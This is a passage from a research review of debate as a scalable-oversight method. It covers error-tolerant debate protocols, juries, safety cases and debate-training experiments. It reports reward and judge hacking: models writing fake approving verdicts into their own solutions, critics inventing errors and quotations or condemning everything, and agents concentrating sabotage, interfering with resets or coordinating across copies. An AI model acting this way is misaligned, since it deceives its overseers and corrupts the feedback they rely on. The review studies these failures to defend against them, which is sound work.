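The researchers describe Bob's effort as comparable to Alice's, but their bound on it grows very quickly with the number of subclaims per round. One factor in the bound is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten, so Alice can split a claim into only a few parts at a time. The proof also shows only that a suitable strategy for Bob exists. Constructing that strategy requires knowing the true answers, so developers could not do it and would have to hope that training finds a similar one.

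In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried and failed to train such debaters. They had two copies of a one-billion-parameter language model debate questions about long passages, with larger AI models in place of the person who answers the last question. The debaters settled into strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses or conveyed no useful information. Guan and Hou attribute this to a mismatch between the theory's incentives and what debaters can learn through training, not just to the model's size. But a model this small is a poor test, since before training it sometimes failed to give a valid probability. The result shows that the incentives are not enough by themselves, but leaves open whether a current model would learn the intended strategy.

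### Honest arguments that the rules reject

If an honest argument is unstable, Bob can defeat it by casting a little doubt on many of its parts. The researchers accept this because the rules cannot distinguish an unstable honest argument from an obfuscated one, and rejecting both is safer. They suggest having a computer check mathematical proofs, where one false line can invalidate the whole proof, and using debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

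Barnes was impressed by the technical work but did not think it should change people's minds much about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She and Christiano had described the problem of telling honest arguments from obfuscated ones, and a judge could always have stayed safe by rejecting anything that might be obfuscated. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) acknowledges that it does not settle whether most questions have stable arguments. It shows that a stable argument exists whenever there are enough independent pieces of evidence, but a judge may be unable to tell whether the evidence is independent. For example, ten studies may look like separate pieces of evidence even though they share a faulty data set.

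A July 2026 revision of *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* corrected the main theorem of an earlier version, which had defined stability incorrectly. Three researchers who found and fixed the error joined as authors, and they later developed a simpler procedure with Brown-Cohen in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*.

In the new procedure, after Alice breaks down a claim, Bob can either show that the argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case Alice loses at once, or pick a subclaim at random to examine further. Suppose Alice says that two thirds of the papers in a field support her claim, when in fact no majority does. She must then have wrongly described at least a quarter of the papers she counts as supportive, so Bob has at least a one in four chance of picking a wrongly described one. If she says that 50 papers out of 99 support it, a single wrong description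 could change the result, and Bob can object that the argument is too sensitive.

Bob only has to understand how the conclusion depends on the subclaims. He no longer has to know which ones are false, or even estimate how likely each one is. Honesty is also the best strategy on every individual question, not just on average. But the chance of catching a lie shrinks with each level. With five levels like the one above, a single debate might have only a 1 in 1,024 chance of catching Alice. Catching her with 95% probability would then take about 3,100 debates, each ending in one human query. That is still far fewer than the 9.5 billion basic claims in an argument where each claim rests on 99 others.

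Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, propose doing without the second debater. They object that debate needs two equally able AI systems, at least one of which has a reason to be truthful. In their procedure, one AI system reports the result of a long computation, and the judge spot-checks the human answers that the computation relied on. If the result would stay the same even with errors in 1% of those answers, the judge has to check on the order of 100 of them. The procedure does not work for unstable computations, because the judge would have to check every answer.

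*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* proves that if the best available argument for a claim has sensitivity ρ at each of d levels, any procedure that can only ask people questions and collect their answers needs a number of human queries at least proportional to ρᵈ. That number can be manageable for arguments with low sensitivity. But if an argument has a thousand steps and every one must hold, the procedure needs about as many queries as there are steps, however honest or capable the debaters are. The researchers conclude that a procedure would need to use some knowledge of how human judgement works to get by with fewer queries.

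## Designing the procedure around the errors that remain

Procedures that reduce a long deliberation to a few questions for humans still treat the humans' answers as correct. But even carefully chosen people with plenty of time to think will sometimes answer wrongly. A designer can accept this and ask which errors the procedure can tolerate.

### What a panel of judges can correct

The simplest remedy is to ask several people and follow the majority. *Jury Theorems*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, traces the mathematics to the Marquis de Condorcet, who studied votes of this kind in 1785. Suppose each of N judges is right with probability p, N is odd, and the judges' mistakes are independent. The majority is then right with probability:

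P = Σ (N choose k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ᴺ⁻ᵏ, added up over every k from (N + 1)/2 to N

If each judge is right 60% of the time and the judges' errors are independent, a majority vote of 11 judges is right about 75% of the time, and a majority vote of 101 about 98%. But if all 11 judges make the same mistakes, the panel is right 60% of the time, the same as one judge.

Real panels fall between these extremes. Suppose that on 80% of questions each judge is right 70% of the time, and the judges' mistakes are independent. On the other 20%, a bias that most people share leaves each judge right only 20% of the time. A single judge is then right 60% of the time overall.

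| Judges | Right on ordinary questions | Right on questions that trigger the bias | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 20% | 60% |
| 11 | 92% | 1% | 74% |
| 101 | Over 99.9% | Under 0.1% | 80% |

The larger panels look much more accurate overall, but they do worse on the questions that trigger the bias, because the majority outvotes the occasional judge who answers correctly. A debater who can steer the argument towards those questions is therefore more likely to win with a wrong answer before 101 judges than before one.

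Some systematic errors differ from person to person, so a panel can average them out. UK AISI lists idiosyncratic priors, limited attention, cognitive biases, flawed reasoning and moral blind spots as sources of systematic error in human feedback. One judge's unusual priors may cancel another's, but voting won't correct a moral blind spot that a whole society shares. *Accord* (2026), a paper about settling disputes on a blockchain, adds that jurors' mistakes become correlated when one party shapes the evidence they all see. Debate has this problem by design, since every judge on the panel reads a transcript that the same two debaters wrote.

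AI judges share even more. In *SLMJury* (2026), which tested small language models as judges, the best three-member jury was right 89.61% of the time, only 0.06 percentage points more than the best single judge, because the top judges made mostly the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that correlated errors left a panel of nine AI judges with about as much independent information as two, and that established ways of combining their votes could not close the gap. A standard formula for the effective number of votes, when every pair of judges has the same correlation ρ, is:

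effective votes = N ÷ (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

Nine judges are worth two independent votes if the correlation between their errors, ρ, is about 0.44. At that correlation, no panel, however large, would be worth more than 2.3 independent votes.

### Diverse juries and judge hacking

In *Judge Hacking in Recursive Debate Protocols*, Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) apply this reasoning to argue on theoretical grounds, as Carro and colleagues report, that systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win and that a diverse jury might prevent this. A recursive debate breaks a question into smaller ones until a person can settle one of them. A dishonest debater therefore needs only one false claim that the judge will accept. With a jury, that claim has to mislead most of the members.

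For example, suppose each judge is wrong about 10% of claims, independently of the others. A majority of three judges is then wrong about 2.8% of claims, and a majority of 11 about 0.03%. But a debater who can choose among 10,000 claims should still find about three that mislead the jury of 11. If the judges all make the same mistakes, about 1,000 of those claims will mislead the jury, no matter how many judges are added.

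Voudouris and colleagues consider it crucial to measure worst-case robustness, or how a jury performs on the most misleading claims a debater can find. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments measured average performance, because the debaters argued for fixed statements.

Diversity is also hard to verify. Judges of different ages, professions and politics may still share a mistake about probability, and a developer who doesn't know about the mistake cannot select people who avoid it. According to Carro and colleagues, Voudouris and colleagues leave open how diverse a jury should be, how much weight to give confident members, whether members should deliberate, and whether to combine people with AI judges.

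### Letting a debater overrule the judge

Irving, then at UK AISI, proposed changing the debate itself in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025). The proposal treats a person as a function H that assigns probabilities to the possible answers to each question, because the same person may answer differently on different occasions. It then assumes:

H is wrong on at most a share ε of the questions drawn from μ

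Here μ is a probability distribution over questions, based on how often each one comes up. Irving hopes developers can deal with the errors in other ways when they know which questions people get wrong.

In the modified debate, Alice tries to convince the judge that a statement is true, and Bob tries to refute it. Bob also chooses a classifier, a rule that determines which of the possible human queries he rejects. He may reject at most a share ε of the queries drawn from μ. If the debate reaches a rejected query, he can replace the person's answer with any answer.

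If the assumption about human error is correct, Bob can reject exactly the queries that people get wrong and supply the right answers. A false claim that depends on a human mistake then fails, even if no argument could have made the judge see the mistake. With unlimited computing power on both sides, Alice can win if and only if she has an argument that would survive errors in any fraction ε of the queries.

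In the prime-counting game, this rule lets Bob correct the judge's mistake, but it also lets him defeat a true claim. There are 31 primes below 128, but a judge who thinks 91 is prime would let Alice win with a total of 32. If Bob can overrule the judge on one number in 128, he chooses 91 and Alice loses. But if Alice truthfully says 31, Bob can dishonestly overrule the judge on 7, declare that it is not prime, and win. Alice can no longer prove any exact total. She can still prove that there are at least 25 primes, because removing one from the count would leave 30.

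The rule therefore guards against false claims but also rejects true ones that have little margin for error. This is reasonable if a wrong answer is much worse than no answer and enough useful claims have several independent lines of support.

A harder problem is which distribution to use for μ. It could be the distribution of questions people normally meet or the distribution of questions trained debaters end up putting to the judge, and Irving warns that the two could be extremely different. People might be wrong about only one ordinary question in 1,000, while the debaters steer nearly every debate to the questions people get wrong. If the limit on Bob's rejections applies to ordinary questions, he could then overrule nearly every query that comes up in practice, and Alice could prove almost nothing. If the limit applies to the questions debaters raise, people may be wrong about far more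 than a share ε of them, in which case Bob cannot correct every error. Developers can observe which questions trained debaters raise, but the limit on human error is an assumption in either case.

Bob's classifier is also far too large to write down, since it covers every possible query. Irving suggests saving a copy of Bob after he has seen the main question. The copy, called Cliff, says whether to reject a query, and the developer resets him after each answer so that earlier queries don't affect later answers. Before the debate, the developer draws queries from μ to check that Cliff doesn't reject too many. Alice and Bob continue from the saved copy, so they know how Cliff will respond. But before hearing the debate, Cliff has to anticipate which human mistakes will matter, which could be very hard. Irving would like to build Cliff gradually as the debate proceeds, but does not know how,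 because different branches can raise the same query.

A reader of the proposal asked how to choose ε by experiment when many of the important questions have no known answers. One reply was to compare ordinary judges with teams of experts who have much more time, which gives some idea of the error rate if μ is known. The other was to raise ε until debate stops being useful for some task, such as AI safety research, and then lower it slightly. This gives the most protection the task allows, which may not be enough to cover the judges' errors.

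The reader also worried that Bob could reject every query relevant to a narrow topic. Queries about one rare disease might make up far less than 1% of all medical queries, so if Bob could reject 1% of them, he could overrule everything people say about that disease. Limiting μ to queries about the disease would prevent this, but then the judges would have to be reliable about that disease, and a developer would need evidence that they are.

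### Two error rates for every check

Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, calculate how many small checks a person should make before accepting a claim. Their setting is closer to consultancy than to debate because the AI system has no opponent. The person questions the system about parts of its argument, rejects the claim as soon as a check fails or time runs out, and accepts it after enough checks succeed.

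Two things can go wrong when a person checks a false claim. The check may happen to miss the flaw, or the person may carry it out incorrectly. Let q be the highest chance that a correctly performed check passes a false claim, and c the lowest chance that the person performs it correctly. Then:

chance that a false claim passes ≤ 1 − c × (1 − q)

A false claim is accepted only if it passes every check, so the bounds for the separate checks multiply. A true claim also has to pass every check, and it passes each one if the AI system answers adequately and the person makes no mistakes. If a is the lowest chance of an adequate answer, a true claim has at least an a × c chance of passing one check, and these figures also multiply. The checks do not have to be independent, as long as each bound holds whatever happened in earlier checks.

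In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, a correctly performed check misses a false claim at most 20% of the time, and the AI system always answers adequately. The person performs the first check correctly 98.5% of the time and becomes slightly less reliable with each additional check.

| Number of checks | Highest chance of accepting a false claim | Lowest chance of accepting a true claim |
|---|---|---|
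| 1 | 21% | 98.5% |
| 2 | 4.5% | 97% |
| 5 | 0.04% | 92% |
| 11 | Below 0.00001% | 80% |
| 12 | Below 0.00001% | 78% |

If the person wants to accept at most 10% of false claims and at least 80% of true ones, they can use anywhere from 2 to 11 checks. With more than 11, even fewer false claims would pass, but slips would cause more than 20% of true claims to fail.

The numbers are much worse when each check covers only a small part of the claim. Zhang and colleagues describe an organiser who checks a conference schedule for conflicts by picking one requirement at random, such as that a speaker's keynote and panel don't overlap. If the schedule breaks one of 20 requirements, each check has only a one in 20 chance of picking the broken one. To keep the chance of accepting a bad schedule below 5%, an organiser who performs 95% of checks correctly must require the schedule to pass 62 checks in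 a row, and the formula then guarantees only about a 4% chance that a good schedule will pass. An organiser who performs 99.9% of checks correctly needs 59 passes in a row, and a good schedule has at least a 94% chance of passing.

Smaller checks help only if they are much easier. In another example, a person has to verify the product of two matrices, which are grids of numbers. Multiplying the matrices again would leave up to a 6.2% chance of accepting a wrong result, because the person might make a mistake. Five quick random tests that take the same total effort reduce this to 3.3% and accept a correct result at least 91% of the time. These figures depend on assumptions about each task's difficulty. When Zhang and colleagues halved the assumed difficulty of the full multiplication, its error fell to 3.4%, and full multiplication accepted correct results more often than the five tests did.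 They also cite a 2020 experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which judges each saw one step of an argument. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but disagreed widely about individual steps, and their combined verdict was unreliable.

The formula allows for systematic error only if developers can limit it in advance. The person must perform each check correctly with probability at least c, even when the AI system chooses its answer to mislead. If the system can find an explanation that always fools this person, c is zero for that check and passing it provides no evidence. The system has little room to mislead someone comparing two times on a timetable, but much more when the person must decide whether an experiment supports a theory. No study has yet measured c for people facing an AI system that is trying to deceive them. Zhang and colleagues tested their approach only with AI models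 in both roles, and whether the accepted answers were more accurate depended on the task and the pair of models.

### Declining to answer

If a procedure can return no verdict, its judges don't have to be right about every question. Debaters will use this option honestly only if the rewards make admitting ignorance better than guessing. Suppose a debater receives 1 for winning with an answer, 0 for losing, and 0.6 for admitting ignorance if the admission is accepted. A debater with a 50% chance of winning should admit ignorance, and one with an 80% chance should answer.

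A fixed reward would also encourage debaters to claim ignorance about difficult questions they could answer. The opponent can discourage this by giving an answer and defending it. If the judge accepts the answer, the claim of ignorance is treated as unjustified and loses. This still relies on the judge, who might accept a false answer that a dishonest opponent defends with an obfuscated argument. Training would then penalise the debater who honestly said that nobody knew.

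The judge can also abstain, which helps if confidence tracks accuracy, as it did for Carro and colleagues. Verdicts with a stated confidence of at least 85 out of 100 were 75.0% accurate, but they made up only 27.6% of the total. The rest were right about 56% of the time, so discarding them would lose little information. A developer who needed 10,000 confident verdicts would have to collect about 36,000.

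A panel can use agreement among its judges, rather than their confidence, to determine when to give a verdict. If 11 independent judges are each right 60% of the time, and the panel gives a verdict only when at least nine agree, it decides about 12% of questions and is right on 95% of them. Under the same rule, the panel in the first table, whose members share a bias on a fifth of the questions, decides 37% of questions and is right on only 67% of them. It is right on 74% when it follows a simple majority. Demanding more agreement makes this panel less accurate because its judges agree most often on the questions where they are all biased.

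How the reward is divided after an undecided debate also affects how debaters argue. If they share it equally, a liar who expects to lose will try to confuse the judge. Irving's modified debate and Zhang and colleagues' checks avoid this by requiring whoever makes a claim to establish it, so that doubt counts against the claim. An opponent can then block a true claim by confusing the judge, which makes the procedure less useful but does not lead it to endorse a false one. UK AISI expects the same tradeoff in prover-estimator debate, since questions without stable arguments get no answer.

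### A safety case that allows for mistakes

A safety case is a structured argument that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, by Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), shows how developers could use debate in such an argument even though the judges make mistakes. The system in the sketch is an AI agent that does AI research inside the company that built it. It works in a data centre with no outside connection, runs for perhaps 12 hours, and sends back something like a research paper. The developers then reset the data centre.

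The argument rests on four claims:

1. Training has taught the agent to play the debate game well.
2. An agent that plays the game well gives wrong answers in at most a share ε of cases.
3. The error rate stays below ε while the agent is in use, because the developers keep training it through debate.
4. An agent with that error rate cannot cause unacceptable harm in this setting.

Human judgement matters most for the second claim. The sketch compares debate with an imaginary procedure that explores every argument and counterargument and asks a simulated human judge about each path. This procedure can find the truth only if both people's systematic errors and the additional errors of the AI model simulating them are limited.

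UK AISI suggests measuring people's errors through trial debates. On subjects such as mathematics, researchers can compare the verdicts with known answers. On subjects without known answers, they can look for known biases but may miss unknown ones. Nobody knows how low the error rate has to be. The simulated judge might also deliberately misrepresent human judgement to help the system being trained. UK AISI hopes to rule this out by showing that the judge model is not capable of it, but that may be difficult if judging well requires a very capable model.

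The sketch excludes questions about values. According to the sketch, moral and emotional biases are likely to matter less in AI research than elsewhere, but good human input will probably still be one of the hardest parts of the argument. Its suggested improvements include letting debaters block claims that people are likely to misjudge, as in Irving's proposal.

UK AISI limits the argument to low-stakes settings, where a few bad actions can do only a little damage, because debate cannot show which of the agent's answers are wrong. The remaining errors might be harmless slips, or all of them might be sabotage that human judges cannot recognise. UK AISI therefore treats every error as the most damaging action available to the agent. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions in a run, each with an independent 0.1% chance of being bad. If sabotage requires ten bad actions, its chance is about one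 in ten million, compared with about 63% if one is enough.

An agent that wanted to do harm would concentrate its bad actions. If the 0.1% limit applies across 1,000 runs, the agent could behave perfectly in almost all of them and take ten bad actions in one. The sketch therefore relies on frequent retraining to catch a change in behaviour, and on resetting the data centre so that separate runs cannot coordinate. UK AISI acknowledges that the agent might interfere with the reset, and that copies of the same system might coordinate without communicating.

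The developers also put the finished paper through several more debates and use it only if it passes all of them. If each debate had an independent 10% chance of missing a false result, all three of three debates would miss it once in 1,000 times. But if the paper depends on an error that the judges always make, it passes every debate, so repeating the check adds no protection against the sabotage UK AISI is most worried about.

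In a high-stakes setting, one bad action could be catastrophic, and retraining the agent afterwards would be too late. Developers would therefore need evidence that the agent behaves the same way in use as it did in training, which debate alone does not provide. Even for low-stakes settings, UK AISI judged in 2025 that nobody could yet make a strong safety argument based on debate. It still considered the approach worth developing because early systems, used under tight restrictions, might do alignment research that makes later, more dangerous systems safer.

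## Testing what training does to the verdicts

Developers can measure a judge's errors on debates collected before training, but training then changes the debates by making winning arguments more common, including those that won because the judge made a mistake. Suppose one answer in 1,000 contains a trick that always persuades the judge, while other answers succeed half the time. If each round of training makes answers more common in proportion to how often they win, the odds that an answer contains the trick double every round. A test before training would show the trick affecting one verdict in 1,000, but it would appear in about half of all answers after ten rounds and in 94% after 14.

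Experiments with untrained debaters can show that a debate helps a judge, but not that the judge's verdicts are safe to train on. An alignment method needs verdicts that are safe to train on, because users receive the trained model's answers.

### Accurate judges that training still exploits

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, trained a small language model on mathematics problems with no opponent and an AI judge as the only source of reward. Before training, they measured how accurately each judge marked ordinary answers. This accuracy poorly predicted whether the model would learn to exploit the judge. Of two closely related judges, one scored 98% and the other 93%. On hard problems, the model learned to exploit the 98% judge in all three runs and the 93% judge in one of three.

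A better predictor was how often the model already produced a certain kind of worthless answer, multiplied by how often the judge accepted it. Exploitation occurred in 12 of the main runs, and in all 12 the first kind of answer the model exploited was the one with the highest product. It was also the kind the judge accepted most often in only six of those runs. The researchers had planted these answers in the model's earlier training because it almost never produced them by itself, so the experiment doesn't show how often such exploitation would arise naturally. But it does show that testing the judge alone is not enough, because a judge's weakness does little damage unless the model tends to produce answers that exploit it.

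### Training with and without a critic

The most direct test of debate training so far is *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, which a team at Google DeepMind published in August 2026. In RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), an AI judge supplies the reward that human raters supply in RLHF. Reward hacking means learning to earn a high reward without doing the task well, and judge hacking is one form of it.

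The team used competition mathematics problems, similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, because every problem has a known answer. Except in one comparison run, they used the answers only to measure the effects of training. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class and used the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which they left unchanged, as the judge. The judge could solve 66.7% of the test problems on its own. The model in training started slightly below that level and soon overtook it.

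In the baseline, one AI system, Alice, writes a solution, and the judge decides whether her final answer is correct. The judge gives eight verdicts, and Alice's reward is the share that favour her. In the debate, a second copy of the model, Bob, writes a critique before the judge decides. If six of the eight verdicts favour Alice, she receives 0.75 and Bob receives 0.25. Both can reason privately, but Bob loses reward if his critique exceeds a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. This game is narrower than the original proposal because Bob has no answer of his own to defend and Alice cannot reply.

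| What supplied the reward | Highest accuracy on test problems | Accuracy after the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts on Alice's solution alone | 72.6% | Fell |
| Verdicts after Bob's critique | 74.7% | Stayed about level |
| The true answers | 77.3% | Stayed about level |

Without Bob, Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy peaked and then declined, and the judge became steadily worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. With Bob, the quality of the verdicts held up for much longer. Debate also recovered part of the accuracy that the baseline lost by not having the true answers:

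(74.74 − 72.63) ÷ (77.30 − 72.63) = 45%

A gain of two percentage points is small. The team calculated a 99.9% probability that debate's peak was really higher, but warned that this figure is overconfident because it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent. The comparison used four debate runs and three baseline runs. What happened after the peak matters more in practice, because on a task without known answers, a developer cannot see when accuracy is highest and may easily train past that point.

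Bob's critiques may not explain all of this stability. To keep two-player training stable, the team cut the learning rate to a quarter of its usual value, and only half of each batch trained Alice's solutions. Alice therefore changed more slowly in the debate runs, which could delay hacking as well as learning. Comparing debate with an equally slow baseline would separate the effect of the critiques from that of slower training.

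### What Alice and Bob learned

Alice learned crude tricks in the baseline, adding comments to her solutions in which she pretended to be the judge or Bob and approved of her own work. These comments appeared in about 90% of her solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in almost all of them by 60%. Meanwhile the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

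One problem concerns a secretary who receives nine letters in order, each placed on top of a pile, and always types the top one. By lunch the secretary has typed letter 8. In how many orders might the remaining letters be typed after lunch? Alice answered 128, but the right answer is 704. She had assumed that letter 9 would always be typed first after lunch, although the secretary might have typed it already or might receive it after typing some of the others. In her solution, Alice then imagined Bob finding no flaws and the judge finding the argument easy to follow. The real judge accepted the solution.

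Bob made this less likely to succeed. In one debate, Alice minimised an expression by using a value that no three positive numbers could produce. Bob pointed this out within his 100 words, and the judge ruled against her. At other times Bob complained about trivial ambiguities in the problem, which rarely won him a majority of the eight verdicts. In some runs he had instructions to confirm correct solutions, and early in training he often did. By the end he hardly ever conceded, whatever his instructions, because conceding lost him reward.

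The same thing happened when the team told debaters to mislead, as training removed the dishonesty only when it lost debates. When the team told Alice to give wrong answers, training reversed this and she reached about her usual peak accuracy. But when they told Bob to mislead a weakened judge, he kept inventing errors because the judge believed him.

The word limit was essential. In early experiments without one, Bob wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate, and Alice's accuracy collapsed. The team concluded that debate training probably leads to judge hacking by default unless the rules restrict the players. The limit also has a drawback, because some errors take more than 150 words to explain.

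Detecting the collapse in accuracy also required known answers. On a question of research strategy, a developer might see only that Bob was writing longer critiques and winning more often, which would also happen if he were getting better at finding mistakes.

The team also weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its evaluation to 50 words, which made it easier to hack. Letting Alice reply to Bob brought accuracy nearly back to the level of ordinary debate with the normal judge, although the arguments were poor. Bob invented quotations from Alice's solution, and Alice responded with accusations in capital letters.

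Being right was not enough to make Bob persuasive. He learned to judge frozen solutions reasonably well when the team rewarded him for judging them correctly himself, but he improved only slowly when they rewarded him for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. The judge may have been too inconsistent for Bob to learn from, or it may have changed its verdict too rarely.

### A fixed source of reward

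The model learned to hack the judge in every single-player setup the team tried. Showing the judge two solutions at once and asking for the better one led to faster hacking. Making Alice write in short numbered steps lowered her peak accuracy and later led to worse hacking. From these results, the team's blog post on *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* hypothesises that a model strongly optimised against any fixed provider of reward, however intelligent, will find and exploit the provider's flaws unless something in training prevents it.

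This is close to Yudkowsky's argument from search, but the team thinks a trained opponent can prevent the problem. Bob improves along with Alice, so a trick that works on the judge today may fail once Bob learns to expose it. In the team's preliminary experiments, critics that did not learn gave results no better than the baseline.

Other evidence suggests that the opponent may not have to learn. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Gould and colleagues (2026) imitated training by generating many arguments and selecting the ones that the judge preferred. Adding a critic improved accuracy, but selecting better critiques added little. Long training, unlike selection, can produce arguments that the model would never have written before, so the benefit of a learning critic might appear only under stronger optimization. The case for self-play depends on whether the opponent has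 to learn, which is still unsettled.

### Better answers from worse verdicts

Wells and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment, which both the DeepMind paper and Carro and colleagues cite. They trained a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters on mathematics, with a much weaker model as judge. One copy proposed a solution and the other criticised it. The proposer's accuracy improved more than it did when the weak judge marked solutions without a critic, but the critic also learned to hack the judge.

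The critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emphatic language, whether or not the solution was wrong. In a version where the critic spoke twice, it learned to agree with the proposer at first and then attack in its final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. The judge rejected more and more correct solutions, yet the proposer's accuracy kept rising.

These results are consistent because this kind of training compares several solutions to the same problem and reinforces those that do better than the rest. Suppose the judge initially accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, and the critic's abuse lowers these figures to 30% and 5%. The verdicts are much worse, but a right answer is now six times as likely to win as a wrong one, so the proposer still learns to give right answers. The danger is that the judge rejects everything, so the proposer learns nothing, or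 that wrong answers start to win more often than right ones.

A hacked judge can therefore be too harsh or too lenient. In the DeepMind baseline, the judge became too lenient and rewarded Alice for wrong answers. With Wells and colleagues' critic, it became too harsh, which weakened the training signal but didn't change its direction. For this reason, the DeepMind team is fairly relaxed about a dishonest Bob. They keep only Alice's first answer after training, and they compare Bob to a lawyer who argues for one side regardless of guilt. But developers who tolerate a dishonest Bob can't later use the judge's verdicts to decide which of Alice's answers to trust.

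One reason for caution about the gain in accuracy is that the results come from a single random seed. The DeepMind team also points out that the model could already solve most of these problems before training, and suggests that Wells and colleagues limited the length of its reasoning for that reason. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the model learning to keep its reasoning within the limit on problems it could already solve.

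### Comparing win rate with accuracy

To detect judge hacking, developers need a set of test questions with known answers that they never use for training. At regular intervals, they can compare how often answers win with how often they are right. The figures below are invented, and each row describes 100 answers.

| Run and stage | Right answers | Answers the judge accepts | Wrong answers the judge accepts | MCC | Answers a held-out judge accepts |
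|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy, start | 60 | 61 | 10 of 40 | 0.60 | 60 |
| Healthy, middle | 70 | 68 | 7 of 30 | 0.63 | 67 |
| Healthy, end | 75 | 72 | 6 of 25 | 0.62 | 73 |
| Failing, start | 60 | 61 | 10 of 40 | 0.60 | 60 |
| Failing, middle | 68 | 78 | 16 of 32 | 0.46 | 67 |
| Failing, end | 55 | 94 | 40 of 45 | 0.19 | 57 |

Halfway through training, accuracy has risen in both runs, and a developer tracking accuracy alone would see little difference between them. But in the failing run, the judge now accepts half of the wrong answers instead of a quarter, and the model has begun to learn from those verdicts. By the end of training, the model wins almost every time but is right less often than when it started.

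MCC is the Matthews correlation coefficient, which the DeepMind team used to measure judge hacking:

MCC = (right accepted × wrong rejected − wrong accepted × right rejected) ÷ √(all accepted × all rejected × all right × all wrong)

This measure is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. It falls when a judge becomes too lenient or too harsh, so it would reveal hacking by either Alice or Bob.

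When two copies of a model debate each other, an even win rate can mean that neither is changing or that both are improving equally. The DeepMind team therefore matched each version of Alice against earlier and later versions of Bob. Alice kept improving for roughly the first 40% of training and Bob for the first 25%, after which neither made consistent progress. If a debater keeps beating its earlier versions while accuracy stays flat or falls, it is probably learning about the judge instead of the subject.

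Testing on new questions does not prevent hacking, because a trick that works on one problem usually works on others. When the DeepMind team trained on only a fifth of the problems, the model's skill at pleasing the judge carried over to new problems better than its skill at mathematics did. Training on even a few questions where the judge is easy to fool could therefore affect the model's answers to many others.

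The test set also has to be large. A developer needs verdicts on about 330 wrong answers at each stage to have an 80% chance of detecting, at the usual significance level, a rise from 25% to 35% in the share of wrong answers that judges accept.

### Judges kept out of training

A held-out judge is one whose verdicts never affect the reward. If a model has learned to argue well, its win rate should rise with held-out judges too, whereas a trick that exploits the training judge's peculiarities may fail with them.

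In an early test, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024, *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*) trained a small model to debate questions about short stories that the judge couldn't see. Training the debaters raised judge accuracy by 4 percentage points, while training a consultant to persuade the same judge did not raise it. The researchers then showed the arguments to a second judge that had played no part in training. The correlation between win rates with the two judges was 0.98 for debaters but only 0.51 for consultants, so part of what the consultants had learned was specific to the first judge. The trained debaters also quoted nearly twice as much of the story, while the consultants mostly repeated themselves.

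Researchers who train models without debate use the same safeguard. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a large model that assesses answers only at evaluation time, so that its assessments stay independent of the reward. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, judges using a rubric (a list of criteria) preferred the trained model, while judges without one preferred the original. The trained model's answers were more complete but less factually correct. A stronger judge reduced the exploitation but didn't end it, and could not correct faults that the rubric didn't cover.

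If a held-out judge disagrees with the training judge, something is probably wrong, but agreement is weaker evidence that nothing is, because AI judges often make the same mistakes. The DeepMind team suggests using a more powerful held-out judge as a substitute for known answers on tasks without them. This is only as reliable as the stronger judge, so developers would first need to test how well its verdicts match the truth on questions they can check.

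### From AI judges to people

The judges in these debate-training experiments were all AI models, but the incentive to exploit a judge does not depend on whether the judge is a human or an AI. Wen and colleagues' experiment showed it with human evaluators, though without an opponent. When they instead rewarded models for actual correctness rather than an imperfect measure of it, correctness rose, human approval rose only slightly or fell, and the increase in wrong answers that people accepted was much smaller. This suggests that the flawed reward, rather than training itself, made the models misleading.

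The particular tricks are less likely to carry over to human judges. A person would probably notice a solution that contained its own favourable verdict, and might distrust a critic that wrote in capitals. But people have other weaknesses that an AI judge may not share, such as believing what suits them. It is also unclear whether a critic would protect people as well as it protected Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. In Carro and colleagues' experiments without training, debate helped people but did little for most AI judges.

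Human judges can also change during training, unlike the DeepMind judge, which stayed the same and could not learn from being fooled. They can compare notes, and developers can warn them about a new trick once someone has spotted it.

In practice, an AI judge that predicts human verdicts would probably give most of the verdicts in training, as Irving and colleagues proposed. Arnesen and colleagues came close to this by fine-tuning their judge on human verdicts from earlier debate experiments. Such a judge is a fixed AI model during training, so the DeepMind results apply to it directly. Debaters could exploit mistakes it copied from people or mistakes that no person would make.

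Developers can tell these apart by asking people to judge a sample of debates from each stage of training, on questions with known answers. If the AI judge accepts a growing share of wrong answers and the people don't, the debaters are exploiting flaws in the AI judge's imitation of human judgement, which more human verdicts would help to repair. If the people also accept a growing share, the debaters are exploiting an error in human judgement, and more verdicts of the same kind would only reproduce it.

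The test should use a held-out panel of people who supplied none of the training verdicts. Asking them whether they felt manipulated would be a poor substitute for checking their verdicts against known answers. In the detective-story experiment in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, 194 judges explained their verdict on an altered debate, and only 13 of them alluded to a bias.

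If half the answers are wrong, getting 330 verdicts on wrong answers requires 660 verdicts at each stage. That takes 165 hours at 15 minutes per debate, or 3,300 hours at five hours per debate. A large developer could easily manage the 15-minute version, but none of these studies has tried it.

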